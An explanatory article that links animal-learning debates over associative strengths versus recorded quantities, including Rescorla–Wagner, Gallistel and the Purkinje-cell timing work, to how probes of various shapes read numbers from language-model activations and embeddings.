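# Whether trained neural networks store exact quantities, and how probes read them out

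## The difference between a strengthened connection and a recorded quantity

An artificial neural network is a computer program built from many simple units and the connections between them, with an adjustable number on each connection. Training changes those numbers step by step until the network performs some task well, such as predicting how a text continues. Large networks can answer questions about quantities, such as the year of a battle, the distance between two cities, or the sum of two numbers. To produce these answers, a network may hold the quantity itself in some form, or it may hold many graded tendencies that lead to the right words, with no part of it standing for the quantity. Researchers investigate this by measuring the network's internal activity and by altering it.

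Psychologists who study animal learning have argued for decades over whether learning strengthens a connection or records a quantity. In a simple conditioning experiment, a tone comes on, and ten seconds later a rat gets food. After some repetitions, the rat goes to the feeder when it hears the tone. One explanation is that each pairing has strengthened a bond between tone and food. The strength of that bond is a single number, the *associative strength*, which measures how strongly one event makes the animal expect another. The other explanation is that the rat has recorded the delay as a value near ten seconds, which it can compare with the time now passing or add to another interval. The associative strength alone does not determine the delay, because a middling strength might come from a few pairings at ten seconds, from more pairings at forty, or from food that arrived only half the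 time.

### The Rescorla–Wagner rule

Rescorla and Wagner (1972), in *A theory of Pavlovian conditioning*, gave the associative account its most influential formula. In the simplified notation of Gershman (2025), in *Bridging Computation and Representation in Associative Learning*, it has two lines:

r̂ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Δwᵢ = α × xᵢ × (r − r̂)

The index i labels a stimulus, such as the tone or the background of the test chamber. The value xᵢ is 1 when that stimulus is present and 0 when it is absent, and wᵢ is its associative strength. The sum r̂ is the prediction of food based on all the stimuli present. The value r is 1 if food comes and 0 if it does not, so r − r̂ is the prediction error. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets what fraction of the error goes into Δwᵢ, the change in strength.

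Suppose a tone is the only stimulus, the learning rate is 0.2, and the strength starts at 0 and is updated once per presentation. The first pairing produces an error of 1 and raises the strength to 0.2, the second raises it to 0.36, the third to 0.488, and further pairings bring it closer to 1. If the food stops, the error turns negative and the strength falls. The calculation doesn't use the tone's ten-second duration, so a twenty-second tone would give the same series.

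The delay does affect the tone's strength if the modeller divides the session into one-second steps. Gershman shows that, when food comes only during the tone, the tone's strength settles at the average number of food deliveries per tone divided by the length of the tone. This is 0.1 both for a ten-second tone that always brings food and for a five-second tone that brings food half the time. Someone could therefore work out the ten seconds from the strength only if they knew that the tone always brought food.

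Associative theorists need not see this as a defect. Rescorla and Wagner, as Gershman notes, preferred to leave open how strengths turn into behaviour, and many later theorists treated timing as a separate process that runs alongside association. On their view, learning makes an animal's behaviour fit its surroundings better but need not describe them. The account is also consistent with what neuroscientists know about the brain, where experience changes the connections between nerve cells and the chemical dopamine appears to signal prediction errors. Associative models can also address time. Thrailkill, Todd and Bouton, in *Effects of conditioned stimulus (CS) duration, intertrial interval, and I/T ratio*, credit a later model of Wagner's with a rich account of how cue length and the gap between trials affect learning.

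### The representational view

The psychologist C. R. Gallistel is the best-known critic of this tradition. *Learning and Representation* (Gallistel, 2017) defines a representational theory as one in which the brain computes a description of the experienced world and keeps it in a form that later computations can use. An ant that keeps track of its way home has to add each new displacement to the sum of the earlier ones, so something in the ant must hold that sum without letting it shrink. For conditioning, the corresponding record is a *temporal map*. *Reconceptualized Associative Learning* (Gallistel, 2025) compares this map to an animal laboratory's data file, with times in one column and events in the other.

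His example is an animal that has spent six hours in a chamber when a noise comes on, followed one second later by a shock. The rate of shocks in the chamber is one in 21,600 seconds, and the rate during the noise is one per second. The ratio of the two rates is 21,600, and its base-2 logarithm, 14.4, is the number of bits of information the noise gives about when the next shock will come. An animal that had recorded the durations would have good reason to fear the noise after a single shock. Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, one shock can also produce a lot of learning if the learning rate is high, but if the learning rates for the chamber and the noise are equal, the shock strengthens both associations by the same amount.

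Ratios of durations matter in practice too. If an experimenter lengthens the delay to food and the gap between trials by the same factor, animals need about the same number of pairings before they respond. *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events* reports this pattern in pigeons, rabbits, mice and rats. Some experiments have found exceptions, though Gershman relays the objection that they did not count pairings up to the first reliable response. The pattern is hard to explain with a theory in which responding follows the summed strengths, because that sum depends on the absolute length of the tone.

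Gershman narrows the gap between the two camps by deriving a rule for estimating the rate of reward, in deliveries per second, that has almost the same form as the Rescorla–Wagner rule. Its learning rate is one divided by the total time the stimulus has been present, and the number it updates is an estimate of something measurable in the world. In his model, the important difference comes afterwards, when the animal compares the rate during the tone with the background rate before responding. Whether a learning rule produces strengths or quantities therefore depends on what its numbers correspond to and how the rest of the system uses them, which the form of the rule alone does not show.

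### Evidence that animals learn the interval

Animals also learn when food will come, which a rate of one delivery per ten seconds does not specify. When food has always arrived at a certain point in a signal and the experimenter then withholds it, responding peaks around the usual time. Fear is timed in a similar way. *It's time to fear! Interval timing in odor fear conditioning in rats* describes an experiment by Davis and colleagues, who gave rats 30 pairings of a light with a shock and later startled them at various delays after the light came on. The startle was generally greatest at or near the training interval.

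When an animal combines intervals it learned on separate occasions, its behaviour is harder to explain as a habit tuned to one particular signal than a single well-timed response would be. Chandran and Thorwart (2021), in *Time in Associative Learning*, give the example of a traveller who knows that the train takes 60 minutes from station B to station A, and 30 minutes from A to the airport. On a first trip from B to the airport, the traveller can expect to arrive after 90 minutes. Psychologists who hold the temporal coding hypothesis believe that animals combine intervals in the same way. They still think that two events must occur close together for an association to form, but they add that the association automatically includes the interval between them.

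Leising, Sawa and Blaisdell (2007) tested this with 80 rats in four groups. In the first phase, which involved no food, each rat heard a 60-second tone and was given a ten-second signal during it, either a flashing light or a series of clicks. The signal began 5 seconds into the tone for the Early groups and 45 seconds into it for the Late groups. In the second phase, the rats received both signals without the tone, one with sugar water and the other without. The Paired groups got sugar water with the signal they had met during the tone, and the Unpaired groups got it with the other signal. Finally, the experimenters played the tone alone and counted each rat's visits to the feeder, second by second.

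| Group | Signal during the tone | Reward with that signal later | Feeder visits during the tone alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early–Paired | from second 5 | yes | more than Late–Paired in seconds 6–15 |
| Late–Paired | from second 45 | yes | more than Early–Paired in seconds 46–55 |
| Early–Unpaired | from second 5 | no | no difference from Late–Unpaired in either window |
| Late–Unpaired | from second 45 | no | no difference from Early–Unpaired in either window |

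The tone had never accompanied sugar water, yet the rats in the Paired groups looked for sugar water at about the right time. Both differences between these groups were statistically reliable (p < 0.01). However, the effect appeared only in the two ten-second windows chosen on the basis of the hypothesis, and an analysis of all 60 seconds found no reliable difference between the groups. An earlier experiment by the same team, with 32 rats, found a reliable difference in the early window only. Since the windows lie 40 seconds apart, the result shows that rats can tell early from late in a minute-long tone, but not that they knew the interval to the second.

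An associative theorist could also reply that the rat's brain might be in a different state at the start of a long tone than at its fiftieth second. Each state could form its own bond with the signal, which has a bond with the sugar water. The late state would then call up the signal, and through it the reward, at the right time. The brain would encode the interval by which bond is strong, without containing any number equal to fifty.

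A design that requires subtraction would test this reply more stringently. *Temporal scaling and computing time in neural circuits* gives the example of a rat that learns that cue B follows cue A after 4 seconds, and later that cue B follows a reward after 1 second. Subtracting the second interval from the first puts the reward 3 seconds after cue A, whereas a chain of bonds running through cue B would call up the reward only at 4 seconds. Rats do respond to cue A in such designs, but Leising and colleagues point out that most of these experiments measured how strongly the animals reacted, not when. Evidence on timing is better in people. In a 2003 study by Arcediano, Escobar and Miller, volunteers pressed a key when they expected an outcome, and they did so at the times the combined intervals predicted.

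### Weights, activations, tokens and embeddings

Researchers can read every number inside an artificial network, including its weights and activations. A *weight* is a number on a connection that scales the signal passing through that connection. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. An *activation* is the value of a unit while the network processes one input, and the word also refers to the list of these values for a whole layer. The network computes new activations for each input from the weights and that input.

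In the simplest case, training reduces error by the Rescorla–Wagner rule given above. Suppose a network has one output, r̂ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, and its error is E = ½(r − r̂)². The slope of E with respect to the weight wᵢ is −(r − r̂)xᵢ. The training program reduces the error by moving the weight a small step against the slope, a method engineers call gradient descent. With a step size of α, the weight changes by α × xᵢ × (r − r̂), which is the same change the Rescorla–Wagner rule gives.

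In a network with many layers, the training program does the same for every weight, calculating the slopes from the output backwards. But a weight deep inside the network no longer links one recognisable event to another, so it is not an associative strength in the psychologist's sense. Each training step only raises or lowers weights. This does not settle whether all the weights together amount to a record, although Gallistel doubts that any pattern of connection strengths could specify a duration.

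Language models, the networks behind chatbots, read and write text in units called *tokens*. A token may be a word, a piece of a word or a number. In some models each integer from 0 to 999 is one token, so a year such as 1815 takes at least two. The model first converts each token into an *embedding*, a list of numbers it learned in training. Each layer then turns the lists it receives into new lists, called *activations*, and the model uses the final activations to compute a probability for every possible next token. In training, the error is larger when the model gave less probability to the token that actually came next. A *probe* is a small model that researchers train to predict a chosen quantity from another network's activations or embeddings.

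### Decodable, stored, used and exact

Suppose someone asks a language model what year Ada Lovelace was born, and the model correctly answers 1815. It is easy to confuse four claims about the number inside the model.

The year is *decodable* if a probe can predict it from the model's activations on cases the probe wasn't trained on. To test this, a researcher would record the activations for a few thousand names, train the probe on most of them along with the true birth years, and try it on the rest, including Lovelace. The result depends on the kind of probe, since a flexible probe may succeed where a simpler one fails. A model can also answer correctly even when a given probe cannot predict the year.

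The year is *stored* if the weights supply it when the input does not contain it. The bare question about Lovelace mentions no date. If the prompt had included an encyclopedia line with her dates, a probe might have found 1815 in the activations just as easily, but the model could have copied it from that line.

To test whether the model *uses* the year, a researcher has to perform an *intervention*, which means deliberately changing the activations or embeddings to see how the output changes. If the researcher shifts the activations to represent 1780, the model should give 1780 as Lovelace's birth year. When asked whether Lovelace or Charles Babbage, born in 1791, was older, it should switch its answer from Babbage to Lovelace. If the answers stay the same, they do not depend on the number the probe found.

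A value is *exact* if a probe recovers it without error over a stated range and at a stated resolution, for example to the year for everyone on a list of people born between 1800 and 2000. The size of any error matters because a model could place Ada Lovelace in roughly the right era just by having learned that "Ada" was a more common name in some periods than in others. A probe that missed by thirty years on average might be detecting only that association. If a probe were right to the year for thousands of people it had not been trained on, the result would be hard to explain unless the model had a record of each person's birth year.

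## Whether connection weights can hold a quantity

If a language model gives Ada Lovelace's birth year and the prompt does not contain it, the year must come from the model's weights. A long-running argument about brains would make this impossible if it also applied to artificial networks. Nerve cells affect one another through junctions called synapses, and modellers usually describe a synapse's strength by a single number, which corresponds to a weight in an artificial network. In *The Coding Question* (2017), Gallistel argues that such a number can affect an animal's behaviour but cannot serve as a record of a duration, a distance or a rate.

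### The argument that nothing can read a synapse

Gallistel starts from how animals use remembered quantities. Bees that forage at one feeding place can learn of a second from the dances of other bees. If they later find no nectar at the first place, they may fly directly from there to the second, a route they have never taken. Setting that course requires subtracting one position from the other, so the bee's brain must store both positions in a form that subtraction can use. A memory for such quantities should also last a long time, use little energy and space, cover both very large and very small values, and be quick to read for a process that has a record's location but no information about its content.

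In the usual model of a synapse, the sending cell fires at a rate r, the synapse scales this signal by its strength w, and the receiving cell gets the product wr. A product of 28 could come from a strength of 4 and a rate of 7, or from a strength of 14 and a rate of 2. The receiving cell has no separate measurement of the rate, so it cannot recover the strength. If learning had set w to 4 to record a four-second delay, no later computation could get the 4 back.

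Gallistel's other complaint is that nobody had proposed a code for writing numbers to synapses. A code is a rule that assigns a physical state to each value, as binary notation assigns 10100 to twenty. He did find one experiment that estimated how much a synapse could store. It identified at least 26 sizes of synapse in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, which would let one synapse hold log₂(26) = 4.7 bits. Picking out one of a million values takes about 20 bits, so five such synapses would be enough if something read them in a fixed order, like the digits of a number. But the experiment didn't show how anything could read even one synapse. Gallistel thinks a molecule inside the cell is more likely to store numbers. Each link in a chain of RNA can be one of four kinds, so it holds two bits, and cells already have machinery that reads such chains.

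He has since repeated the argument with the researchers whose experiments he relies on. Gallistel, Johansson and colleagues (2022), in *Quantitative properties of the creation and activation of a cell-intrinsic duration-encoding engram*, write that a synapse connecting a cue to a response "does not encode anything". They say a code would have to be an invertible mapping, in which each duration produces its own physical change and each change corresponds to one duration. Any scheme that stores durations in weights can be tested against this criterion.

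### The Purkinje-cell experiment

Gallistel's main evidence comes from *Memory trace and timing mechanism localized to cerebellar Purkinje cells* (Johansson, Jirenhed and colleagues, 2014). The paper builds on a form of conditioning in which a neutral signal, such as a tone, comes a fraction of a second before a puff of air to the eye. After enough repetitions, the animal blinks just before the puff is due. Purkinje cells, large nerve cells in the cerebellum at the back of the brain, control this blink. They normally hold it back by firing dozens of times a second, and a pause in their firing releases it. Each Purkinje cell receives signals about possible cues through some 200,000 thin *parallel fibres* and signals about the puff through a single *climbing fibre*.

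The experimenters worked with ferrets whose cerebrum they had disconnected from the rest of the brain. One electrode stimulated parallel fibres in place of the tone, another stimulated the climbing fibre in place of the puff, and a third recorded the Purkinje cell. At first, stimulating the parallel fibres raised the cell's firing slightly or had no visible effect. After 30 to 200 or more pairings at a fixed interval, the same stimulation made the cell stop firing, and firing resumed at about the time the climbing-fibre signal was due. The pause occurred even if that signal never came.

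The later analysis by Gallistel and colleagues includes 22 cells trained this way, at intervals of 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds. The pause began and ended later in cells trained with longer intervals, roughly in proportion to the interval. But the timing also varied from trial to trial. The standard deviation of the pause's end time was typically 22% of its mean, or about 66 milliseconds for a pause that ends at 300 milliseconds on average. A single pause therefore gives only a rough estimate of the trained interval, which can be improved by averaging over many trials.

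Johansson and Hesslow (2014), in *Theoretical considerations for understanding a Purkinje cell timing mechanism*, describe a response timed to a 150-millisecond interval that was the same whether they stimulated with eight pulses in 17.5 milliseconds or 81 pulses in 800 milliseconds.

These results are a problem for the standard explanation of timed blinks. Most models assume that different parallel fibres become active at different moments after a tone begins, and that learning changes the synapses of those that are active when the puff arrives. The fibres then supply the timing, so the synapses need not contain the interval. But in this experiment the electrode drove the fibres directly with evenly spaced pulses, so they should have carried no such pattern. The pause also persisted when a drug blocked nearby inhibitory cells, which might otherwise have supplied the timing. It disappeared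 when the experimenters blocked mGlu7, a receptor on the Purkinje cell's side of the parallel-fibre synapse. Johansson and colleagues concluded that the timing mechanism is inside the Purkinje cell. They also held, according to Tee and Taylor's *Where is Memory Information Stored in the Brain?* (2021), that "mere strengthening or weakening" of the synapses could not explain the time course of the pause.

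This conclusion depends on the parallel fibres delivering to the cell just the pulses that the electrode produced. Gallistel and colleagues call this the crucial assumption and consider ways it could fail. One possibility is that the stimulation also excites inhibitory cells that respond after a range of delays, and that learning selects among those. They reply that the drug should have blocked such cells, that no one has observed these delays in them, and that this alternative would not explain the role of mGlu7. These replies make the alternative unlikely, though they rest partly on nobody having found inhibitory cells with the required delays.

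Even if the timing mechanism is inside the Purkinje cell, it could be at the synapse. *A biochemical mechanism for time-encoding memory formation within individual synapses* (Mandwal, Orlandi and colleagues, 2021) proposes a model in which the chemistry of individual synapses stores the memory of the interval. The experiment is evidence against storage in a synapse that has only a strength, but real synapses contain many molecules that could hold more than one value.

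The experiment also does not identify a code. Johansson and Hesslow suggest that the cell contains a few kinds of molecular timer, each with its own built-in delay, and that learning selects a combination of them. Their illustration needs only three kinds, with delays of 150, 250 and 350 milliseconds. Training at 150 milliseconds selects only the fastest kind, and training at 215 selects a mixture of the two fastest, which gives a response at about 200. Such a cell would store the interval in the proportions in which it combines ready-made timers. This is closer to the models that Gallistel criticises, in which learning selects among nerve cells with different delays, than to a number encoded in molecular symbols.

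When experimenters retrain a cell on a different interval, the pause at the old time dies away while a separate one develops at the new time, rather than one pause shifting gradually between them. Cells trained on two alternating intervals can show two peaks. A single adjustable value in the cell would have to pass through the values in between, so these findings count against any model that relies on one such value, whether it is a synaptic strength or the concentration of a molecule.

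This has limited relevance to artificial networks. The experiment is good evidence that one kind of interval memory in ferrets is not a set of synaptic strengths, but whether a synaptic strength could hold an interval is a separate question. A model in which we can inspect every number can help answer it.

### The rate in a Rescorla–Wagner weight

The Rescorla–Wagner rule is a convenient first case because a stimulus that is present always has an input of 1. While the tone is on, its contribution to the prediction equals its weight, so Gallistel's problem of an unknown input does not arise. We still need to work out which quantity the weight holds after long training.

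Let the tone last T seconds and bring R food deliveries on average, and suppose the rule updates the weights once a second with a small learning rate. The tone's weight changes only while the tone is on, and it stops drifting when the errors in those seconds cancel out. This happens when the prediction during the tone equals the average amount of food per second of tone:

w(tone) + w = R / T

The background of the test chamber is always present, so its weight changes in every second. Since the errors during the tone already cancel out, the errors between tones must also cancel out, and this makes w equal to the average amount of food per second between tones. If food never comes between tones, w is 0, which leaves:

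w(tone) = R / T

Gershman uses this result. The weight stays near 0.1 both for a ten-second tone that always ends with food and for a five-second tone that ends with food half the time, because the errors add up to zero in both cases. During the ten-second tone, the error is −0.1 in each of the nine seconds without food and +0.9 in the second with food. Two five-second tones, one of which ends with food, also contain nine seconds without food and one with it, so the errors are the same. The weight would also be 0.1 if food came at random moments during the tone, once every ten seconds on average.

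The weight therefore holds a rate but not the interval. A second weight could supply the missing information if the rule updated it once per tone instead of once per second. That weight would settle at the average number of deliveries per tone, which is 1 for the ten-second tone and 0.5 for the five-second tone. Dividing this average by the first weight gives 10 seconds and 5 seconds, respectively. The two weights together would determine the interval, but another part of the system would have to do the division.

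Even as a rate, the value depends on how the modeller divides up time. With half-second steps, the weight for the ten-second tone is 0.05. Gershman's own rule avoids this because it works in continuous time. But it also needs the total time the stimulus has been present, which the weight does not contain.

Gershman places the difference between the associative and representational theories in the response rule, and his reason is easiest to see when food also comes between tones. Suppose one delivery comes during a ten-second tone and nine come in the following 90 seconds. The background weight is then 9/90 = 0.1, and the tone's own weight is 0.1 − 0.1 = 0. The two weights still sum to 0.1, as they did when food came only with the tone. If an animal's responding followed this sum, it would go to the feeder during the tone equally often in both cases. Real animals respond less when food is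 just as frequent without the tone, as one would expect, since the tone then doesn't help predict food.

The learning rule has registered this difference, because the tone's weight is 0.1 in one case and 0 in the other. Adding the weights together hides it. In the representational theory, the animal responds when the following ratio exceeds some threshold:

(tone rate + background rate) / background rate

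If food is equally frequent with and without the tone, this ratio is (0 + 0.1)/0.1 = 1, and the animal has no reason to respond to the tone in particular. If food comes almost only with the tone, the ratio is very large.

Gershman uses an experiment that Rescorla published in 2000 to argue against one possible defense of the associative account, that the response depends only on the cue's weight. In the experiment, food was equally frequent with and without the cue, and the animals responded about equally to the cue and to the chamber. When Rescorla tested the cue in a new chamber, however, they responded to it more than to the chamber alone. If the response depended only on the cue's weight, it would not vary with the chamber in this way.

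Gallistel himself lists rates among the quantities that a brain must represent, so here a weight holds one of those quantities. Gershman says that brains might store rates as synaptic strengths or as molecular codes inside cells, and that choosing between these will take further assumptions and experiments.

### A code from durations to weights

A weight can also hold a duration. *Networks that learn the precise timing of event sequences* (Veliz-Cuba, Shouval and colleagues, 2014) described a code for this three years before Gallistel wrote that no one had proposed one. The paper's simulated network has one group of nerve cells for each event in a sequence. After training, a brief cue to the first group makes the network replay the whole sequence, with each event lasting as long as it did in training.

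A cue switches on group 1, which then keeps itself active. Group 1 excites group 2 through a connection of weight w, but at first too weakly to switch it on. While group 1 is active, a temporary process called *facilitation* multiplies the connection's effect by a factor that rises from 1 towards a maximum, P. When the weight times this factor reaches a threshold θ, group 2 switches on, and inhibition shared by all the groups switches group 1 off. A smaller weight needs more facilitation to reach the threshold, so it produces a longer delay.

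After t seconds, the facilitation factor is P − (P − 1)e^(−t/τ), where the time constant τ determines how quickly it rises. For group 2 to switch on after exactly T seconds, the weight times the factor must equal θ at that moment. This gives the weight that encodes a duration T:

W(T) = θ / [P − (P − 1)e^(−T/τ)]

Solving the same equation for T gives the duration that the network replays from a weight w:

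T(w) = τ × ln[(P − 1) / (P − θ/w)]

The second formula holds for weights between θ/P and θ. Group 2 switches on immediately if the weight is θ or more, and never switches on if the weight is θ/P or less. Between these limits, weights and durations correspond one to one, so the mapping is invertible, as Gallistel and colleagues require.

In the network's standard settings, the threshold is 0.5, the maximum facilitation is 2 and the time constant is 1 second. The formulas then give these values:

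| Duration | Weight | Shift in replayed time if the weight is off by 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.359 | about 6 ms |
| 1 s | 0.306 | about 14 ms |
| 2 s | 0.268 | about 51 ms |
| 3 s | 0.256 | about 150 ms |

The code becomes less precise as durations grow, because facilitation levels off. All durations above two seconds are stored as weights between 0.25 and 0.268. A five-second duration has a weight of about 0.2508, and lowering that weight by 0.001 would prevent group 2 from ever switching on. The precision of a stored duration therefore depends on both the precision of the weight and the process that turns it back into time.

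Real synapses may be much coarser than this. Suppose, for illustration, that a weight in this network could take only 26 evenly spaced values from 0.25 to 0.5, matching the number of synapse sizes in the experiment that Gallistel discusses. The neighbouring weights 0.36 and 0.35 would give delays of 0.49 and 0.56 seconds, but 0.27 and 0.26 would give 1.91 and 2.56 seconds. The network could store short delays fairly well but could represent almost no delays longer than two seconds.

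As in Gallistel's argument, the receiving group still gets only a product, here of the weight and a facilitation factor. The network avoids the "wr" problem because the facilitation factor follows the same curve every time, so the moment at which the product reaches 0.5 depends only on the weight.

Each weight is learned by a *local* rule, meaning that its change depends only on its present value and the activity of the two groups it connects. In training, one stimulus drives group 1 for T seconds, then another drives group 2. The weight decays while group 1 is active alone. For about 30 milliseconds after the changeover, both groups count as active under the rule, and the weight grows towards a ceiling. A longer first stimulus allows more decay, so the final weight is smaller. When the first stimulus lasts one second, each repetition closes about four-fifths of the remaining gap between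 the weight and its final value, so a few repetitions bring it very close.

This final weight matches the one W(T) requires only if the constants of the learning rule fit those of facilitation. In particular, the weight must decay during training with the same time constant as facilitation rises during replay. If the strength of the decay is wrong by 5%, the replayed time is off by about 5%. Veliz-Cuba and colleagues chose constants that fit, and trained the network ten times on four events lasting 0.6, 0.4, 1 and 0.5 seconds. A brief cue then made the network replay the events in order with the right durations. When they retrained the same network on the events in a different order and with different durations, it learned those too.

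With random variation in the training times, the replayed events were slightly too long on average, and their spread increased with their length. Adjusting the constants removed the bias in the average.

This network is a counterexample to the claim that no code exists for writing a duration to a weight. It would be a poor model of the ferret's Purkinje cell, because retraining changes its weight gradually, and the replayed time changes with it. Its designers also chose the groups, the facilitation and the learning rule so that the code would work. The result therefore leaves open whether gradient descent would produce a similar code in a network not designed for it.

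### Reading a weight whose input is known

A unit in an artificial network typically computes a weighted sum of its inputs, which Tee and Taylor write as y = Σ xᵢwᵢ. Nobody can recover a particular weight from y alone, because many combinations of inputs and weights give the same sum. Gallistel's "wr = 28" is the same problem with only one term. But if one input is 1 and all the others are 0, the sum equals the weight on that input.

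A language model's first step is to turn each token into a list of stored weights, called an embedding. Its embedding table has one row for each token and one column for each value in an embedding. Suppose the only tokens were the integers from 0 to 999, so that the table had 1,000 rows. The token 7 would then correspond to a list of 1,000 inputs, with a 1 in the position for 7 and 0s elsewhere. Multiplying this list by the table gives the row for 7, because every other row is multiplied by 0. If that row begins 0.3, −1.2, 0.8, so does the embedding that the model passes on. In practice, the program gets the same result by copying the row instead of multiplying.

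Here the input r is known to be 1, so if the product is 28, the weight must be 28. The table also works by address, because the token determines which row the model reads, whatever the row contains. Gallistel describes neural network models as lacking such memory, which is incorrect for this part of a language model. Many artificial units also have a *bias*, a trained number added to the sum, which works like a weight whose input is always 1.

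Training adjusts the row for "7" in whatever way improves the model's predictions of text. The row might record only which words tend to appear near "7", so the fact that the model can read it does not mean that it contains the number seven. Researchers have to test whether they can recover the value 7 from the row, and how accurately.

Deeper in the network, the inputs vary, and the units usually cannot recover individual weights, but the network may work without this. Suppose a unit multiplies a length in inches by a weight of 2.54 to convert it to centimetres. An input of 10 produces 25.4, and the weight cannot be calculated from that output alone. The weight still holds the conversion factor, and the network uses it correctly for every input. Gallistel's argument shows that the factor is not available as a number for other purposes, such as telling a user how many centimetres are in an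 inch, but it does not show that the weight holds no quantity.

Gallistel's demand for a memory that can be written as well as read is harder to meet. A language model's weights stay fixed once training ends, so if it is given a new date, it can hold that date only in its activations while it processes the text. Storing the date in the weights takes further training. An animal that learns a delay from a single experience, by contrast, has to store it at once. Gallistel notes that engineers have proposed adding a separate read-write memory to neural networks, and he takes this as a sign that the weights are not enough.

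Fixed weights are more stable than synapses, and in that respect are better suited to long-term storage. Tee and Taylor describe evidence from mice that the small outgrowths that hold many synapses keep appearing and disappearing even when the animal is not learning, so it is unclear how a memory could outlast them.

The most important part of Gallistel's objection is that many computations must be able to use the same stored number. A bee's memory of a feeding place is useful because the bee can use the same position to fly there from the hive, to fly there from another feeding place, or to compare distances. The network of Veliz-Cuba and colleagues stores a duration in a weight and can reproduce it only as a delay. It can add two durations by replaying them one after the other, but it would need extra machinery to measure the delays before it could subtract one from the other or determine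 which is longer.

All of a model's later layers can use the values in an embedding, but a fact such as Lovelace's birth year has no row of its own in the embedding table. The model has to produce the year from her name, through many layers and a very large number of weights. One set of weights might lead to "1815" when someone asks for the year, and another set to "Lovelace" when someone asks whether she or Babbage was younger, without the two answers sharing any stored value. Or both answers might depend on the same year in the activations. Inspecting the weights one at a time would not distinguish these possibilities, so researchers look at the activations that the weights produce together.

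## How a probe reads a quantity from a network

To fit a probe, a researcher needs many inputs whose correct values they already know. Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, used questions of the form "What is the sum of 123 and 456?" The numbers had two to ten digits, with 1,000 entries for each length. They tested Mistral-7B and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2.

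A language model computes a separate list of activations for every token at every layer, so a researcher has to choose which ones to probe. The activations at a token can depend only on that token and the ones before it, so if a model splits 123 into three tokens, the activations at the "1" cannot reflect the whole number. Zhu and colleagues therefore probed for the first number at its last digit, and for the model's answer at the last token of the prompt. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, gave Google's Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "327+471=" and used the activations at the equals sign, just before the model writes its answer.

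Researchers usually fit a separate probe at each layer and compare the results. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) leaves the first few layers out of its averages because a model needs several layers to combine the tokens of a long number.

The researcher then divides the examples. Zhu and colleagues used 80% to fit the probe, 10% for validation and 10% for the final test. Researchers use the validation set to choose a layer or a setting, because choosing with the test examples would make the final score too favourable.

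It also matters whether the test numbers appeared in the probe's training. If the probe was trained on 123 in one question, testing it on 123 in another shows only that it can recognise that number again. Levy and Geva trained their probes on 1,800 numbers and tested them on 200 others. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, also had to split their data by number, because they probed embeddings and a model has only one embedding for each number token. They divided the numbers from 0 to 999 into 20 parts and held out each part in turn, so every number was tested by a probe fitted without it.

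### The shape that each probe assumes

A *linear probe* predicts the quantity y from the activations h₁, h₂ and so on by a weighted sum:

ŷ = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Fitting the probe means choosing the weights and the constant b that minimise the sum of squared errors, Σ(y − ŷ)², over the training examples. The probe is accurate only if the quantity grows evenly along one direction in the space of activations, so that going from 10 to 20 changes the weighted sum as much as going from 90 to 100. The activations can vary in other ways, as long as that variation cancels out in the sum.

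A layer of a mid-sized language model has several thousand activations, which may be more than the number of training examples. A linear probe can then fit those examples perfectly by putting huge weights on tiny accidental differences. *Ridge regression* discourages this by adding a penalty for large weights, and minimises

Σ(y − ŷ)² + λ(w₁² + w₂² + …)

The constant λ sets the size of the penalty. For a single activation h, measured from its average, the best weight is Σhy / (Σh² + λ). If λ is 0.1, as in the probes of Zhu and colleagues, the penalty shrinks this weight by 0.1% when Σh² is 100, but by half when Σh² is 0.1. Like an ordinary linear probe, a ridge probe assumes that the network encodes the quantity linearly, but it favours quantities that show up as large differences in the activations.

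A probe of the logarithm predicts log₂ y with a weighted sum and then converts the result back:

ŷ = 2^(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b)

A logarithmic probe assumes that every doubling of a number moves the activations by the same amount, so that 10 is as far from 20 as 1,000 is from 2,000. This suits data with a wide range, where errors on the largest numbers would otherwise dominate the fit. The probe's errors are proportional to the number, so if the predicted base-2 logarithm is 0.1 too high, the probe overshoots 50 by about 4 and 5,000 by about 360. Kadlčík and colleagues also tried a logarithmic probe, adding one to each number before taking the logarithm so that the probe could handle zero.

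A *circular probe* assumes that the network arranges values around a circle and returns to the starting point after a period T. Levy and Geva fit two weighted sums, c and s, to the coordinates of a point on the circle, and then recover the value from the angle:

c ≈ cos(2πy/T),  s ≈ sin(2πy/T)

ŷ = (T/2π) × atan2(s, c)

The function atan2 gives the angle of the point (c, s) around the centre, measured here from 0 to 2π. With a period of 10, the numbers 7, 17 and 27 share an angle, so the probe recovers only their last digit. Levy and Geva fitted one circular probe to each digit and joined the results into a number. Sun and colleagues also used a circular probe, but chose its weights to get the right digit from the angle, rather than fitting the two coordinates separately.

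A linear probe does badly on a circle because a weighted sum measures position along one direction, and most positions along that direction match two points on the circle. If the digits 0 to 9 are spaced exactly evenly around a circle, the best linear probe predicts 3.5 for both 0 and 4, and 1.9 for both 1 and 3. This may be why Sun and colleagues found little with a linear probe, while their circular probe identified the first digit of Gemma's answer about 92% of the time in the last layers.

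They did about as well with a *logistic* probe, which computes a separate weighted sum for each digit and picks the digit with the highest sum. This works for digits arranged on a circle. If θ is the angle on the circle and θ₇ is the angle for 7, the weighted sum for 7 is cos θ × cos θ₇ + sin θ × sin θ₇, which equals cos(θ − θ₇) and is largest when θ = θ₇. Some papers, including *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), also call this a linear probe. One paper can therefore report that linear probes fail and another that they succeed, even when both describe the same encoding.

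A logistic probe that treats each number as its own class cannot predict a number that was absent from training, because it needs training examples of every class. Kadlčík and colleagues avoid this problem by describing each number with a fixed list of sines and cosines. Their probe learns to match embeddings to these lists and picks the number whose list fits best. Since a formula gives the list for any number, the probe can pick one that had no training example.

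The last common type is a small non-linear network, often called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which puts a layer of units between the activations and the prediction:

uₖ = max(0, weighted sum of the activations + constant)

ŷ = v₁u₁ + v₂u₂ + … + b

Zhu and colleagues used 256 such units, and Sun and colleagues used 512. An MLP assumes little about how the network encodes a quantity, but it may calculate a quantity that the network never calculated, such as the sum of two numbers present in the activations.

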